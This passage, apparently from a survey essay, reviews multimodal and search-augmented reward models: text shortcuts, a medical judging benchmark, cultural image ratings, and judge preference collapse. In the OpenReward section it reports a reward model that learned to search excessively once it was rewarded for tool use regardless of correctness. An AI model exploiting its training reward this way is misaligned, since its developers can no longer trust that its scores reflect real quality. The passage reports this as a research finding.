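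A good overall score can come from something unrelated to the image. Li, Fan and colleagues trained scoring layers on models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, using the same kind of edited captions. The smaller model scored higher overall on Multimodal RewardBench, 70.8% to 65.9%. But it scored 99.8% on the safety and bias questions, compared with 18.7% for the larger model, because length affected the two models' scores in opposite directions. The larger model scored higher on correctness, preference, knowledge, mathematics and coding, 65.8% to 60.2%.

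Benchmark scores also did not predict which scoring layer would choose the best of 16 responses. Li, Fan and colleagues trained another layer on the policy's own responses, which automatic checks had labelled as successes or failures. The captions this layer chose mentioned absent objects at a rate 5.1 percentage points lower than the policy's default captions. Yet it scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, another general benchmark, compared with 66.9% for the layer it replaced. The researchers used the same measure of absent objects to label training data and to test the result, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error.

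### Scores that hardly depend on the image

Even a reward model that receives an image may judge mainly by the text. Li, Wen and colleagues tested this by removing the images from three comparison datasets. The table shows pairwise accuracy when the training and test pairs came from the same dataset.

| Dataset | With images | No images in the test | No images in training or the test |
|---|---|---|---|
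| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 82.5% | 85.4% |
| POVID | 100.0% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 84.3% | 85.5% |

Removing the images made little difference because the text was usually enough to identify the winning answer. POVID's losing answers, for example, are correct answers with invented details added, so a reward model can learn to penalise irrelevant description. Length is only part of the problem, since text-only models remained accurate when the researchers balanced the lengths of the winning and losing answers.

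These shortcuts worked poorly on other datasets. Average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1% when reward models trained on one dataset were tested on pairs from another. On these unfamiliar pairs, the multi-modal model was on average 39.5 percentage points less accurate when a text-only model was wrong than when it was right. Some of the pairs that the text-only model got wrong may be harder or have wrong labels, but such a large gap suggests that both models relied on many of the same clues.

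As a remedy, Li, Wen and colleagues trained a text-only model alongside the multi-modal one and gave more weight to the pairs the text-only model got wrong, where the image is most likely to matter. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. This shows that reward models can learn to depend less on text, but that including an image in the input doesn't guarantee they use it.

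### Medical images

Medicine is a demanding test because a plausible report can be wrong about the patient. *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,026 questions about medical images, covering 13 organs or body regions and eight hospital departments. The researchers kept questions that fewer than three of five small models could answer, and clinicians then checked them. Twelve models wrote answers, and the researchers drew two at random for each question.

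Three general practitioners with four to five years of experience chose the better answer on accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality. Of the 32 models tested as judges, OpenAI's o1 agreed with the doctors' overall choices most often, at 68.9%, followed by Qwen2-VL-72B at 65.3%. Five models built for medicine scored between 51% and 58%, so medical training gave them little advantage as judges. Newer models may do better.

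Typical scores on the benchmark were about 55% for accuracy and close to 60% for comprehensiveness. Creativity scores varied widely between models. The table gives examples for abdominal images.

| Judge | Accuracy | Relevance | Comprehensiveness | Creativity | Responsiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 64.9% | 66.7% | 69.1% | 65.3% | 67.9% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 65.8% | 65.8% | 76.0% | 69.6% | 65.8% | 64.6% |
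| GPT-4o | 59.5% | 59.5% | 73.4% | 68.4% | 62.0% | 48.1% |
| GLM-4v | 63.3% | 60.8% | 81.0% | 36.7% | 57.0% | 62.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 61.6% | 61.6% | 71.2% | 30.1% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| MedDr, a medical model | 57.0% | 65.8% | 67.1% | 68.4% | 60.8% | 59.5% |

Comprehensiveness may be easier to judge because a reader can often see from the text alone that one answer covers more. In the doctors' guidelines, "creativity" means clinical insight, such as noticing subtle signs and proposing an early diagnosis. The models were instead prompted to judge how original and innovative each answer is. Some models may have scored below 50% because they judged a different quality from the doctors.

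The published scores call for some caution. Several organs are listed with 80 cases, but most models' percentages for them are possible only with about 50, and all the scores together fit roughly 760 cases instead of 1,026. With 50 cases, a score could be off by about 14 points, so differences between organs mean little. GPT-4o's published overall score of 52.1% also doesn't match the 56% average of its organ scores.

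Med-RewardBench doesn't compare judgements made with and without the image, so it can't show how much the judges used the image. One published example suggests that GPT-4o didn't use it much. The question asks what a particular image of a retina mainly shows. One answer says abnormal blood vessels, and the other describes what the retina's vessels do. GPT-4o prefers the second answer for covering more of what such images can show, and doesn't address whether the vessels in this image are abnormal.

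### Images of Southeast Asian culture

Fewer tests use culturally specific images. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) compares four image reward models with human ratings from SEA-VL, a collection of images about Southeast Asian cultures. The researchers drew 500 pairs in which people had rated one image higher and counted how often each reward model scored the same image higher. VisionReward-Image matched the human ratings most often, but the researchers used the slightly less accurate UnifiedReward to filter their training data because it was faster.

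This test gives only indirect evidence of cultural judgement. The researchers averaged people's ratings across several categories, so an image could score higher for reasons other than its portrayal of a culture. They also paired the images at random. A more direct test would use a photograph of one ceremony and two captions that differ only in which ceremony they name, then repeat the comparison with a photograph of the other ceremony. A reward model that didn't use the image would score the same caption higher both times.

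### Looking up the facts

A search may help a reward model more than an image when the evidence it lacks is a published fact. Themis, an early example from *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2023), used a calculator to find an arithmetic error and web search to check factual answers. In *OpenReward* (2025), Hu, Shi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search Wikipedia, scientific papers and the medical database PubMed before choosing between two long answers.

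The model received a reward for a correct verdict, and a bonus if it also used a suitable tool. When it received the bonus regardless of whether the verdict was correct, it began searching excessively. A reward model can therefore learn to exploit its own training reward, much as a policy exploits a reward model.

The table shows accuracy on medical questions. Both models in the last row were built on Qwen2.5-7B and trained on the same pairs, but with different methods.

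| Judge or reward model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.0% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 58.0% |
| Models trained on Hu and colleagues' pairs | 65.0% | 91.0% |

The 91% probably overstates how well the model recognises good medical advice. For each pair, a language model wrote one answer using a reference document and one without it. The answer that used the document counted as the winner, though the other might also have been correct. If the search finds the same document, the reward model only has to pick the answer that matches it. DeepSeek-V3.1 preferred the answer written without the document about two-thirds of the time, which could mean that it judged badly or that the labels don't always identify the better answer.

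The benefit was smaller when Hu and colleagues used the reward model to select training data. A 7-billion-parameter policy's average score on three tests of knowledge and truthfulness rose from 45.9% to 48.0% when their model selected the data, and to 47.1% when RM-R1 did.

A look-up is most useful for catching errors that contradict a written source, such as an unsafe dose, a known drug interaction or a misquoted statute. It could catch the hundredfold overdose in Farrow and colleagues' study if the reward model looked up the dose. A look-up works only if the source is current, and this model's copy of Wikipedia dated from 2018.

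A search can explain what pneumonia usually looks like, but it can't show what is on a patient's X-ray. It also may not reveal a question the doctor should have asked. Similarly, in the legal benchmark, reference answers helped judges with knowledge questions but hardly helped with drafting.

### A judge that rewards one way of answering

Adding images could also introduce new biases. Liu (2026), in *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse*, claims that a judge's preferences narrow a model's behaviour more on visual tasks than on text tasks. In the experiment, DeepSeek-chat answered each task twice, once with a strategy drawn from a list of 11 and once with a fixed strategy, step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o chose the better answer. A win multiplied the drawn strategy's weight by 1.08 and a loss by 0.96, so winning strategies were drawn more often.

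Liu measured collapse by dividing the standard deviation of the weights by their average. This ratio is 0 if all 11 strategies have equal weight and about 3.2 if one strategy has all the weight. It was 1.46 with GPT-4o as the judge, 0.72 with random verdicts and 0.46 when DeepSeek-chat judged its own answers. Step-by-step reasoning ended with 48.4% of the weight, while three strategies intended for images shared 9.1%. The ratio was 1.46 for visual tasks and 1.35 for text tasks.

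However, these "visual" tasks contained no images, so little can be learned about how GPT-4o judges visual reasoning from the low weight of the strategy that bases answers on the picture. Step-by-step reasoning was also both a candidate strategy and the fixed comparison, which Liu acknowledges gave it an advantage.

The numbers are also inconsistent with the published method. The experiment had 16 rounds. If all the strategies started with equal weights, 16 wins in a row would raise one strategy's share from 9% to only about 26%, not 48.4%. Either the starting weights were unequal or the description leaves out part of the procedure.

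Liu later used real images in ten runs, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, to test whether weights learned on text tasks carried over to image tasks. The final weights differed considerably from those learned on images alone. But 30 small updates can't erase the starting weights, so some difference would remain under almost any judge. The concern is reasonable, but the study doesn't show that images make collapse worse.

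### Creativity and tact

Studies of multi-modal and tool-using reward models mostly test factual judgements, such as whether an object is in a picture or a claim matches a document. None tests whether extra input helps a reward model judge creative writing or tact. Jin, Yuan and colleagues' benchmark could include such qualities because its annotators wrote their own criteria, but all three annotators were doctoral students in computer science, and the published results don't separate creativity or tact from other criteria.

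Extra input might help a reward model in some cases. A recording could reveal that a joke depends on a pause, and a photograph of a funeral could show which customs the family follows. But the model would still have to learn whether listeners find the pause funny, or whether the family would want a letter to mention those customs.

Researchers could test directly whether a reward model uses what an image shows by asking members of the community to choose between two condolence letters after seeing a photograph of the funeral. The reward model would then judge the same letters with that photograph, with no photograph, and with one from an unrelated funeral. If the unrelated photograph improved the model's agreement with the community as much as the correct one did, the model would not be using what the photograph shows.
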